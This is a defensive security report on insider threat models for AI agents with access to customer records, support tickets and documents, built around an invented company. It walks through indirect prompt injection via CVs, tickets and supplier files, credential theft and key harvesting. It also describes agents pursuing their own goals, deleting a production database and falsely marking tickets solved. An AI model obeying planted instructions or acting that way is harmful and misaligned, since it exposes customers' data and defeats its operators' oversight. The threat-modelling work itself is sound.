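# Insider Threat Models for AI Agents with Access to Customer Records, Support Tickets and Internal Documents

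## Enterprise AI agents and the idea of an insider threat

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access to an organization uses that access, knowingly or not, to harm it. Security teams developed the idea for people, such as a salesperson who copies the client list before resigning or a clerk who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong address. Companies now connect AI systems to the same databases those people use. An enterprise agent is a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that uses software tools to read and act in company systems, taking some steps without supervision. A threat model for such an agent is a written account of what the agent can access, who might use that access to cause harm, and how.

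There are few good counts of the AI agents that companies use. The closest official figure is for the US military. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites government figures according to which GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Most of them may never set up an agent, but staff can build agents on the platform, and the department lets those agents work with its most sensitive unclassified data. For companies, the evidence is mostly testimony from people who sell security products. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, an access-management vendor, described organizations deploying autonomous agents with broad and often persistent permissions. His account is plausible, but it doesn't indicate how many agents are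 in use.

### One ticket from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to a software company's help desk because her latest invoice is higher than she expected. The ticketing system opens a ticket. Software around the language model then copies her message into a prompt (the text the model works from), below instructions that the company's developers wrote earlier.

Because the model cannot open a database itself, it writes a short structured request to find the customer with this email address. The surrounding software carries out the request through a connector, a link with stored permission that lets the agent read or change another system. The software then adds the customer's record to the prompt, including her plan, discount, renewal date and some notes from her account manager. The model next requests a search of internal documents on discounts, and the software adds a few passages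 of pricing policy to the prompt. The model uses this information to draft a reply explaining that the discount lapsed at renewal. In some companies an employee reads the draft before it goes out, while in others the agent sends it directly. The agent then writes a note in the customer's record and closes the ticket.

Each of these steps is legitimate and would be logged as an authorized action. But by the time the model drafts the reply, a single prompt contains the developers' instructions, a private customer record, internal policy and a stranger's message. The message is untrusted text, meaning any text the agent reads that someone outside the company, or without the relevant authority, could have written. The connectors would also fetch another customer's record if their permissions allowed it. Their access depends partly on whether the agent uses an employee's permissions or has its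 own. Using an employee's permissions is common, according to a post on the website of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, but a training company sponsored the post and it gives no figures.

### What the three systems hold

A customer relationship management (CRM) system is a company's database of customers, contacts and deals. Salesforce sells one of the best known, and Silverman (2026), in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, names Toyota and Uber among the companies that use its technology. According to *Customer Relationship Management Software*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, an intruder can expect to find names, email addresses, phone numbers, purchase histories and records of support conversations. Thieves often use this data to target the company's customers. A phone number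 alone is of little use, but with a recent purchase and a support history, a thief can write to the customer in the company's name about something that really happened. The same details also help with SIM swapping, in which the thief persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another handset.

Such thefts continued through 2026. In June an intruder entered the integration infrastructure of Klue, a market-intelligence vendor, and reached sales data belonging to Klue's customers, some of them security companies (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). In October Genesys, which makes call center software, disclosed a theft from its own CRM environment (Arghire, 2026, *Genesys Hack Exposes Customer Data From Internal Systems*). These cases are evidence that attackers want this data, regardless of how they get access to it.

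Ticketing systems hold customers' requests and the company's replies, which can contain sensitive information such as passwords. In August 2025 attackers copied support cases from Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites. They took contact details, subject lines and the body of the correspondence, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). In its own account, Cloudflare said that it never asks customers to put passwords or keys in a support case, but that customers trying to fix a fault may paste them in anyway, along with logs. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which programs use to log in to other programs. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all.

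Cloudflare was one of hundreds of victims. Google's threat analysts judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). The thieves got in by using stolen access tokens belonging to Salesloft Drift, an AI chatbot that the victims had connected to their Salesforce accounts, rather than through a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

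A document store, such as SharePoint, Confluence or a shared drive, holds what employees write for one another. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2018, last revised October 2025) lists network diagrams, system documentation, snippets of source code, project schedules, credentials for test systems and links to other internal resources. Intruders read this material largely to work out where to go next. In the SolarWinds compromise, the espionage group APT29 searched victims' internal wikis for information on their products and business operations. MITRE also notes that companies sometimes leave these stores open to far more people than they intended. An employee may never come across a file that everyone can technically open, but a search tool with that employee's permissions can find it in seconds.

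The three systems are not strictly separate in practice. MITRE classes Zendesk, which many companies use for support tickets, as CRM software, and Cloudflare kept its tickets in Salesforce. One connector may therefore give an agent access to both customer records and support tickets.

### What the official definitions require

The US government's definition of insider threat comes from a White House policy of November 2012, included in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. An insider is any person with authorized access to a government resource, including information, networks and systems. The threat is that such a person will harm national security by using that access, "wittingly or unwittingly." Officials wrote the policy with classified information in mind, and it remains in force. The task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) still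 organizes its advice around the policy's minimum standards, and adds that agencies can apply the same practices to sensitive unclassified material.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that advises private firms on security, has a definition that fits companies more closely. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes the potential for an insider to use authorized access, or an understanding of the organization, to harm it. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) adds that the harm can come from "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts" and can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. This means someone may see records they should not, change them wrongly, or make them unusable. The third definition comes from the CERT insider threat center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which keeps a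 database of more than 3,000 insider incidents. SEI's *Insider Threat* defines the threat as the potential for an individual who "has or had" authorized access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally," in a way that could negatively affect the organization.

All three definitions have essentially the same two parts, authorized access and harm through its use. They differ slightly in whom they cover. CISA and CERT include people whose access has ended, such as a former employee whose password still works, while the 2012 policy mentions only people who have access. Only CISA accepts knowledge of the organization in place of access. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, identify the same two parts. They are arguing for the government to treat AI models as insider risks, but the official texts support their reading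 on this point. None of the definitions requires malice.

An analyst can begin by asking what an enterprise agent's access permits and what loss would follow if that access were misused, and leave motive for later. This is convenient because people disagree about whether language models have motives.

All three texts refer to a person or an individual, so they leave open whether the agent is itself an insider. Newer guidance does not settle the question either. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, and the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. SecureWorld noted that the guide leaves out the risk from AI systems operating inside the company.

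Practitioners usually sort human insiders by how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious insiders** intend it. CISA describes people who leak information or sabotage equipment for personal gain, or to get even after a missed promotion or a dismissal. Some collude with outsiders, who recruit them for fraud or theft.
- **Careless insiders** do not. One loses a storage device full of customer data; another mistypes an address and sends a confidential document to a competitor. CISA separates negligence, where the person knows the rules and ignores them, from honest accident, which it says organizations can reduce but never wholly prevent.
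- **Compromised or unwitting insiders** supply the access while somebody else supplies the intent. An attacker may steal an employee's password and log in as that employee, or may deceive the employee into doing the damage personally.

CISA has no separate category for the last group and lists clicking a link in a phishing email under accidents. Haber, in the comments to SecureWorld, keeps the group separate, which is more useful for enterprise agents because both of its variants also occur in software. An attacker can steal an agent's credentials and use them directly, as the Drift thieves did with a chatbot's tokens, or deceive the agent into misusing its own access.

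### Confused deputies and injected instructions

Computer scientists knew a version of this second problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

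A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It had no way to specify to the operating system that it was writing the statistics on the company's authority and the debugging output on the user's. Hardy also observed that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, an agent can answer questions safely for months, then become unsafe when an administrator adds another connector.

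Hardy's solution for the compiler was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, the company gives it another for the statistics file, and the compiler uses each for its intended purpose. A user without permission to write to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

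Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in the centre's December 2025 piece *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is a recruiting tool that gives a model an instruction to score a CV against the job requirements, followed by the CV itself. Without logging in to any system, a candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them.

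SQL injection, a problem in older software, looks the same. An attacker types a database command into the name field of a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the form entry separately so that the database never treats the entry as a command. The fix works because databases already handle commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token from everything before it, including both the developers' instructions and the candidate's hidden line. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark untrusted passages, or scan for suspicious ones, and some of these measures make attacks harder. David C thinks they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology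 lacks. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. This is an expert's forecast about current designs, not a proof, but a company choosing what to connect this year has to work with those designs.

In the help-desk example, the customer's message plays the same role as the CV, and anyone with an email address can send one. David C's rule for judging the possible damage is to consider the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the agent that answered the invoice question, the worst case is that a stranger could look up any customer the connector will return, read any document the search can find, alter customer records and send email in the company's name.

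## Mapping what the agent can reach

An agent's reach is all the records it can read, change or send under its current permissions. A company needs to know that reach to apply David C's rule, so the first step in a threat model is to list it, with one row for each connector. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, puts an inventory of agents at the top of its checklist. The inventory covers trial agents as well as finished ones, and records who is accountable for each, what it is for, which systems and data it can reach and which actions it can take. It is also worth recording whose identity each connector uses and how long its permission lasts.

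Suppose the agent that answered the invoice question belongs to Pellworth, an invented software company with 2,000 staff. Pellworth has 400,000 customer contacts in its CRM system and 1.2 million documents in its document store. People outside the company write about 3,000 support tickets a week. The agent answers routine tickets without an employee checking the reply, and staff can also ask it questions in a chat window. It runs on a service account, a software identity whose permissions do not depend on who is using the agent. That account can read every contact, ticket and document.

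The document count is invented but plausible. *Already Inside*, an August 2026 analysis of 159 organizations by the security vendor Material Security, found an average of nearly 3 million sensitive files per organization, though a few very large organizations may raise that average.

A support worker at Pellworth who opens 60 customer records a day, 250 days a year, opens 15,000 a year. Even if she never opened the same record twice, she would need about 27 years to open all the records the agent can query today.

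### Filling in the inventory

All four of the agent's connectors use the same service account.

| Connector | Can read | Can change | Can send | Permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM system | All 400,000 contacts, with deals and account notes | Contact details and notes | Nothing | Until someone revokes it |
| Ticket queue | Every ticket, old and new | Ticket status and internal notes | Replies to whoever wrote the ticket | Until someone revokes it |
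| Document search | All 1.2 million documents | Nothing | Nothing | Two years |
| Email | Nothing | Nothing | Messages to any address | Two years |

Reading, changing and sending have separate columns because a company that approves a familiar product by name may also be approving actions nobody thought about. Glean's *Agent identity* lists the access that the workplace search vendor gives its own connectors: the one for GitHub only reads, the one for Slack reads and posts messages, and the one for Jira and Confluence reads and writes. Access to Salesforce depends on what the customer's administrator allowed. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a new write action or a new destination, so someone has to review the row again when that happens.

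"Can send" is the easiest column to get wrong. An email connector obviously sends data, but so does any tool that requests a web page or loads an image, because the agent can write data into the address it requests, and whoever runs the server there can read it. If Pellworth's chat window loads images from the web, "nothing" is the wrong entry for document search.

Other agents belong in the inventory too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's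 email. An inventory of only the first agent's connectors would not have shown that it could trigger a payment.

The value in the last column determines how long an attacker can exploit a mistake or a theft. The Drift thieves needed only tokens that still worked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how companies usually handle service accounts: a developer creates a long-lived credential, embeds it in a configuration file and gives it standing permissions that nobody reviews. The alternative is an identity document that is valid for minutes and renews automatically. Permissions can also remain after the people who understood them have left. Microsoft (2026) lists ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. They include published agents that nobody has used for weeks but anyone can still call, and agents whose owners have left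 the company.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

The main alternative to a service account is delegated access, in which the agent acts with the permissions of the person using it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), the documentation for a widely used ticketing system, describes both options. By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever started it, but it can also run as an "AI user", with fixed roles of its own.

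Delegated access keeps employees from using the agent to read data they have no permission to see. If a support worker asks for the finance director's salary, the agent searches with the support worker's permissions and finds nothing. Delegated access is riskier when the user has broad permissions. If an administrator asks the agent to summarize a ticket, the agent runs with all of the administrator's permissions, and an instruction hidden in the ticket can make it use any of them, even though the task required access to only one ticket. Glean describes a similar case in which an agent inherits an executive's entire access.

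Delegated access also requires a person whose permissions the agent can use. Pellworth's agent picks up tickets at night, when no employee is there, and the customer who wrote the ticket has no account in the CRM system. Glean adds that a scheduled agent running on somebody's token fails silently when the token expires. These practical problems lead companies to use service accounts even when they would prefer delegation.

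The logs may show the employee as the author of everything the agent did. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent appears as the user, from true delegation, in which the access token names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. The agent has the same reach either way, but only true delegation lets an investigator tell the agent's actions from the employee's afterwards.

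A service account has a ceiling, which an administrator sets. The chief executive's question opens no more than a trainee's. Unfortunately, the trainee's question also opens no less than the chief executive's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the resulting failure with a set R of permitted pairs, each consisting of an identity and a resource it may access. The agent becomes a confused deputy when it opens a resource for which

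(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

An agent can have permission to open a resource that the person asking is not allowed to see. For example, if the agent has access to the HR database for administrative work, an employee can get everyone's salary just by asking for it, without any attacker or hidden instruction.

ServiceNow's documentation describes almost the same arrangement as a feature, because an agent with higher roles can complete a task that would fail under the user's own. Both descriptions are reasonable. An agent that resets passwords for employees who cannot edit accounts is useful because its permissions exceed theirs. The risk depends on whether the agent returns only the result of the task or also the records it had to read. ServiceNow also warns that its access control lists determine who may start an agent and have no effect on what the agent can access afterwards.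 An auditor who checks only those lists will not find out which records the agent can reach.

A service account also makes every ordinary employee's password more useful to an attacker. In a scenario from *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), an attacker takes over one user's account and asks the company's agent for source code that the user isn't allowed to open. The agent has permission to open it, so it complies. At Pellworth, an attacker who stole the password of any employee with access to the chat window could query all 400,000 contacts.

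Some agents run on the personal credentials of the employee who built them. Microsoft lists this among its ten misconfigurations because every user then inherits the builder's permissions. It combines the weaknesses of the other two arrangements, since the access is as broad as one person's job and is open to everyone who can reach the agent. Sources disagree on how often this happens. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at BeyondTrust, states in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials by default. Microsoft says that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that a builder who changes this gets a warning, but it also says in the same post that the builder's credentials are the default for "certain tools", which may explain the disagreement. A company should check the setting for each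 connector instead of relying on either account.

Neither arrangement determines whether a particular action is right. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests authorization in enterprise agents with tasks where the deciding facts are in records the agent has to look up. For example, an agent that pays suppliers may have permission to submit a payment, and its user may be entitled to request one, but a verification record shows that this recipient should not get it. The inventory shows the most the agent can do, and company policy usually permits much less.

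### Old permissions and new search

Delegated access is only as good as the permissions it copies, and in most document stores those permissions are years old. Someone shares a project folder with the whole company because that is quicker than naming six colleagues, and the folder stays open after the project ends. Few colleagues come across it, but an agent searches it along with everything else, so an employee who asks how pay rises work may receive a paragraph from somebody's salary review. This doesn't violate the software's access rules, because the employee already had permission to open the file.

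Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's files and email. Its advice to administrators says that Copilot draws on broadly shared files the user doesn't know about. Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* lists the usual causes: sites set to public, a default that shares new files with everyone, folders that no longer inherit the restrictions of the folder above, and a built-in group called "everyone except external users". Microsoft recommends that companies begin preparing for Copilot by removing permissions granted to that group.

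Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* tries to measure excess permissions. Oso, which sells authorization software, and the data security firm Cyera examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions and touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. The 4% includes people who never used an application at all, and workers who used any permission used 17% of what they had. A 90-day window also misses work that happens once a year, so some unused permissions may still be needed. The 9% is more relevant here because it counts individual records. It suggests that an agent with an average worker's permissions could reach about eleven times as much sensitive data as the worker touches in a quarter. Oso also suggests that an agent would go through all of it in seconds, but says this is an illustration, not a finding.

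The same problem is more concentrated in CRM systems. In Salesforce, the View All Data and Modify All Data permissions override the normal rules about who may see which customer. Oso found that about 5% of users have administrative access in many organizations, but nearly 30% do in some. In those organizations, it is not rare for an administrator to lend an agent too much access.

Agents are also accumulating excess permissions. Ospin, in a report covered by Security Magazine, found that 60% of agents set up with more than the default access could do everything their connectors allowed, and that employees without an engineering background had built 67% of agents. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a survey commissioned by the agent-security vendor Zenity, found that 53% of organizations reported an agent exceeding its intended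 permissions. Ospin and Zenity both have something to sell, and the survey depends on what respondents thought they had intended, though intended limits are hard to enforce if nobody wrote them down.

Pellworth's service account makes matters worse than oversharing alone would. It reads all 1.2 million documents, including the ones whose owners restricted them properly.

### The three-condition test

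An inventory does not show which rows are dangerous together. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) proposed a quick test for this in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text, and can communicate outside the company. If any one of these conditions is missing, the attacker cannot steal data this way.

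Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", listed 17 cases of this kind that researchers had reported since April 2023, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is decent evidence for the test, because removing one condition was enough without making the model immune to hidden instructions. However, a vendor can only do this for its own product. A company that combines connectors from several vendors may create all three conditions itself.

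Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and turns it into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, whose developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to sensitive data, or require a person to check each message to an unfamiliar recipient.

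The important difference is that Meta's C covers changes to records as well as data leaving. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers*, because his own test covers only theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", when an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reading, but B becomes the property that a company has to judge most carefully.

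Applied to Pellworth, the two versions disagree about the CRM connector:

| Connector | Private data | Untrusted text | Sends data out | Changes records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM system | Yes | Yes: customers fill in web forms | No | Yes |
| Ticket queue | Yes | Yes: outsiders write the tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Document search | Yes | Yes: some files came from suppliers | No | No |
| Email | No | No | Yes | No |

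The CRM connector meets two of Willison's conditions but has all three of Meta's properties. An instruction typed into a web form could make the agent replace the email address on another customer's record. No data leaves Pellworth when the address changes, but the next invoice goes to the attacker. The ticket queue meets all three conditions on both lists. Limiting replies to the ticket's author does not help, because the author may be the attacker.

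Document search and email each seem tolerable alone, but both feed the same prompt, so an instruction in a supplier's file can make the agent take data from the document store and email it out. The test therefore has to cover the whole agent, and Pellworth's agent fails it. The agent also goes against official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies issued together, puts privilege first among five kinds of risk. According to Biometric Update, the agencies advise companies not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data.

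If an employee approved every outgoing reply and every change to a record, Pellworth would satisfy Meta's rule, though Meta cautions that people may approve without looking. OpenAI, discussing an agent that drafts replies to customers, adds that approving the message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or block other routes by which data could leave.

Some harms pass both versions of the test. An employee can ask the agent for salaries and get them through the service account without any untrusted text being involved or any data leaving the company. Meta states that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so it also excludes an agent that merges the wrong two customer records. Because the answers are only yes or no, a connector that could read 400 contacts would get the same row as the one that reads Pellworth's 400,000.

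## Naming the adversaries and their objectives

Pellworth's inventory lists what its agent could do. To decide which threats to fix first, the company also needs to know who might cause harm through the agent and what they would want. A threat model pairs each source of harm with each objective and checks every pair against the inventory. The sources include accidents, because none of the official definitions of insider threat requires malice.

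### Five sources of harm

**An outsider who plants text** needs no account at Pellworth. They only need to open a ticket, fill in a web form or supply a file, as long as the agent later reads the text. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists service desks and ticketing systems among the places where attackers can leave such text, and notes that it may sit there for a long time before it has any effect. The attacker writes in ordinary language and doesn't need to program, but probably needs some trial and error because outsiders can't see the agent's prompt. The closest human case is the unwitting insider, an employee deceived by a stranger.

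**A thief who steals the agent's credentials** starts with a working token or key, which opens everything the service account can reach. Stealing it takes ordinary computer intrusion skills. MITRE notes that companies often leave an agent's keys in poorly protected configuration files for convenience. The thief can query the CRM system without involving the language model, so the model's ability to refuse suspicious requests offers no protection. The human equivalent is a compromised insider whose password has been stolen. An attacker who controls a connector also fits here. One technique in ATLAS uses an email tool that sends the right message but silently copies it to an attacker, who can then use the connector's permission without deceiving the model.

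**An employee or customer who misuses the agent** already has a legitimate way to talk to it and only has to ask. An employee who does this for gain is a malicious insider, and one who ignores the rules out of curiosity is a negligent one. An administrator who can edit the agent's instructions starts with more access than other staff. A thief with an ordinary employee's password can do only what that employee could, so Pellworth should include that theft in this category. Customers have no real counterpart among human insiders and are more like a caller who talks a clerk into discussing someone else's account. A ticket is both a request and untrusted text, so Pellworth needs a rule for counting each case once. Under that rule, a customer who openly asks for another customer's record is misusing the agent, and a customer who disguises an instruction as something else is planting text.

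**An agent that makes a mistake** may confuse two customers with the same name or misread a policy. No adversary is directing it, so skill does not matter, but the mistake can involve anything the agent has access to. Such mistakes resemble those of a careless insider, in particular the kind CISA calls accidents.

**An agent that pursues a goal the company did not set** can use all the access it has been given, and may have read documents about how the company supervises it. Its skill as an adversary depends on the model's capabilities. Its effects resemble those of a malicious insider, whether or not a model can have a motive.

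A single incident may not be enough to distinguish an agent with another goal from one that made a mistake. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) uses a coding agent that deleted a production database as its example of a rogue agent. But the episode began when the agent made up a maintenance task, which could equally be an error. The agent's behavior after a correction is better evidence. An agent that was wrong about the facts should stop once it has the right ones, while an agent with another goal may look for a different way to reach it.

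Other authors classify attackers by the component they control. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists five classes: unprivileged outsiders, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders and developers, and compromised services. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists four, including a malicious agent working among other agents. These classes help an engineer decide where to put a check, but they barely cover harm that occurs without an attacker. The closest example is a misconfigured agent, which the second paper mentions.

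That paper does state what attackers cannot do, which many threat models omit. It assumes that they cannot forge a digital signature without the key or alter sealed logs without detection. Pellworth should also write down its own assumptions so that someone can check whether they are true.

### Eight objectives

An objective is the result an adversary wants, regardless of how they get it. Two of the eight objectives involve data reaching people who are not entitled to it. Exfiltration moves the data out of the company, while internal exposure shows it to an employee or another customer. The table gives an example of success for each objective in each system. A mistake can produce some of the same results without anyone intending them.

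| Objective | CRM system | Support tickets | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | A competitor gets the contact list with renewal dates | A thief gets customers' correspondence | A rival gets next year's price plan |
| Internal exposure | One customer learns another's discount | A reply quotes somebody else's ticket | A support worker reads a salary review |
| Harvesting passwords and keys | A login left in an account note | A token that a customer pasted in | Credentials in a setup guide |
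| Gaining further permissions | An ordinary user becomes an administrator | A false request gets an account unlocked | A restricted folder opens to a new reader |
| Altering records for fraud | Invoices go to the attacker's address | A note falsely records an approved refund | A payment form shows new bank details |
| Deletion or disruption | Wrong details replace correct ones | Urgent tickets close unanswered | Staff lose the recovery instructions |
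| Learning how the company works | Who manages which customer | How support staff verify callers | Who can approve a payment, and up to what amount |
| Extortion | A threat to publish customer details | A threat to publish complaints | A threat to publish legal advice |

Harvesting a key and gaining permissions with it are separate steps, though they are easy to confuse. An attacker may find a key that has expired or that opens only a test system. The distinction matters because a company can replace the key between the two steps.

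An attacker can start learning how the company works by questioning its agent. MITRE lists asking an agent which tools it has as one way to discover its configuration. From the answer, the attacker could learn whether the agent can send email, and so whether a theft is worth attempting.

### When stolen data is a means

Dehghantanha sorts attackers' goals into enablers, which help the attacker do more, and outcomes, which cause the damage. Privilege escalation and persistence (keeping access for later) are enablers. Fraud, wasted computing resources and data exfiltration are outcomes.

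Exfiltration from these three systems is often a step toward another objective as well as an objective in itself. The Drift thieves apparently copied support cases mainly for the credentials inside them. A stolen contact list can also help with fraud, because a thief who knows a customer's renewal date and discount can send a convincing false invoice. The thief could instead use the list for extortion, without contacting any customers. MITRE notes in its definition of exfiltration that data may be valuable in itself or useful for staging later operations.

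Some adversaries want only the data, such as a salesperson who takes the client list to a new employer. But if Pellworth records theft as the final goal in every case, it will count the cost of notifying customers and miss the false invoices that can follow. For each kind of data, it should record the most damaging next use and the system where it would happen. That system often belongs to a customer, and Pellworth cannot monitor it.

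### Crossing sources with objectives

With five sources and eight objectives, Pellworth has 40 cells to consider. Each entry describes how the harm would happen through the agent's current connectors. A dash means that a mistake cannot have that objective.

| Objective | Planted text | Stolen credentials | Employee or customer | Agent's mistake | Agent's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Email or ticket reply | Direct query | Email to a private address | Email to the wrong address | Email or ticket reply |
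| Internal exposure | No gain | No gain | Chat answer or ticket reply | Wrong record in a reply | Chat answer or ticket reply |
| Harvesting keys | Search, then reply | Direct search | Chat question | – | Ruled out |
| Further permissions | Email to IT staff | Email to IT staff | Email to IT staff | – | Email to IT staff |
| Fraud | Changed contact details | Changed contact details | Changed contact details | – | Tickets falsely marked solved |
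| Deletion or disruption | Overwritten contacts, closed tickets | Overwritten contacts, closed tickets | Overwritten contacts, closed tickets | Wrong contact overwritten | Overwritten contacts, closed tickets |
| Learning how the company works | Search, then reply | Direct search | Chat question | – | Document search |
| Extortion | Threat to publish | Threat to publish | Threat to publish | – | Threat by email |

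Pellworth discards a cell if it would require a connector to read, change or send something in a way the inventory doesn't allow. For example, an agent with its own goal could find a password in a document, but none of its four connectors can use that password to log in to another system, so Pellworth rules out that cell. Pellworth would have to restore it if someone gave the agent a tool for running code.

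The inventory also rules out parts of cells. Document search is read-only, so nobody can use this agent to forge or delete a document. If each cell covers three systems, there are 120 combinations, and this removes ten of them (two objectives, in one system, for all five sources). Nor can anyone use the agent to encrypt the documents and hold them to ransom. The contacts are less safe, because a thief could copy the details, overwrite them and offer to sell them back.

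The table keeps the row for gaining further permissions, even though no connector can change anyone's role. The agent can use the email connector to write to any address, including the IT department's. A request for access from the company's own agent may look routine, and an employee could grant it. Each cell in the row therefore depends on a person making a mistake.

The two "no gain" entries are less well supported because they depend on a judgement about motive. An outsider probably has no reason to show Pellworth's data to Pellworth's staff, but the inventory would permit it. Thirty-two of the 40 cells remain.

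### Two cells in full

An attacker can plant text in a support ticket to harvest keys. The attacker needs an email address and a believable problem with the software. The ticket includes an instruction to look for login details, and the agent must mistake it for part of its task. The agent can then search old tickets and all 1.2 million documents and put what it finds in a reply to the attacker. The access listed in the inventory allows each of these steps. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test with a similar result, in which an agent with access to a CRM system forwarded an internal access token to an outside email address.

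The attacker needs only one working key, so limiting how many records the agent can read per hour would do little. The number of keys in the tickets and documents matters more. Pellworth can search its own text for keys, as Cloudflare did after its theft, and replace any it finds. If it found none, the cell would matter much less, even though the agent's permissions had not changed.

The other cell is a mistake that causes internal exposure. Two customers named Maria Lopez work for different firms. One writes to ask about her discount, the agent retrieves the other's record, and the reply quotes a price that the other firm negotiated privately. The query and the reply are both permitted and routine, and no adversary or untrusted instruction is involved.

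This harm depends on the CRM connector returning records unrelated to the ticket. If the connector returned only the record matching the sender's address, the agent could still make arithmetic errors but could not confuse the two customers. A filter for malicious instructions would have no effect, because the ticket contains none. Pellworth would probably learn of the error only if the recipient complained.

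### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit best known for its lists of software security risks, published a Top 10 for agentic applications on December 9, 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, illustrates several entries with real cases but others with hypothetical ones, such as a fake agent that intercepts messages. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* is therefore somewhat generous in describing the list as built from real incidents, not theory.

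For Pellworth, the list's main contribution is its coverage of harm that persists or spreads. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information that can affect an agent's answers weeks later. Trust exploitation can defeat human approval. In Sotiropoulos's example, a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the agent reported that it had checked the policy. The list also covers rogue agents, which his summary describes as "autonomous insider threats" and which most attack catalogues leave out.

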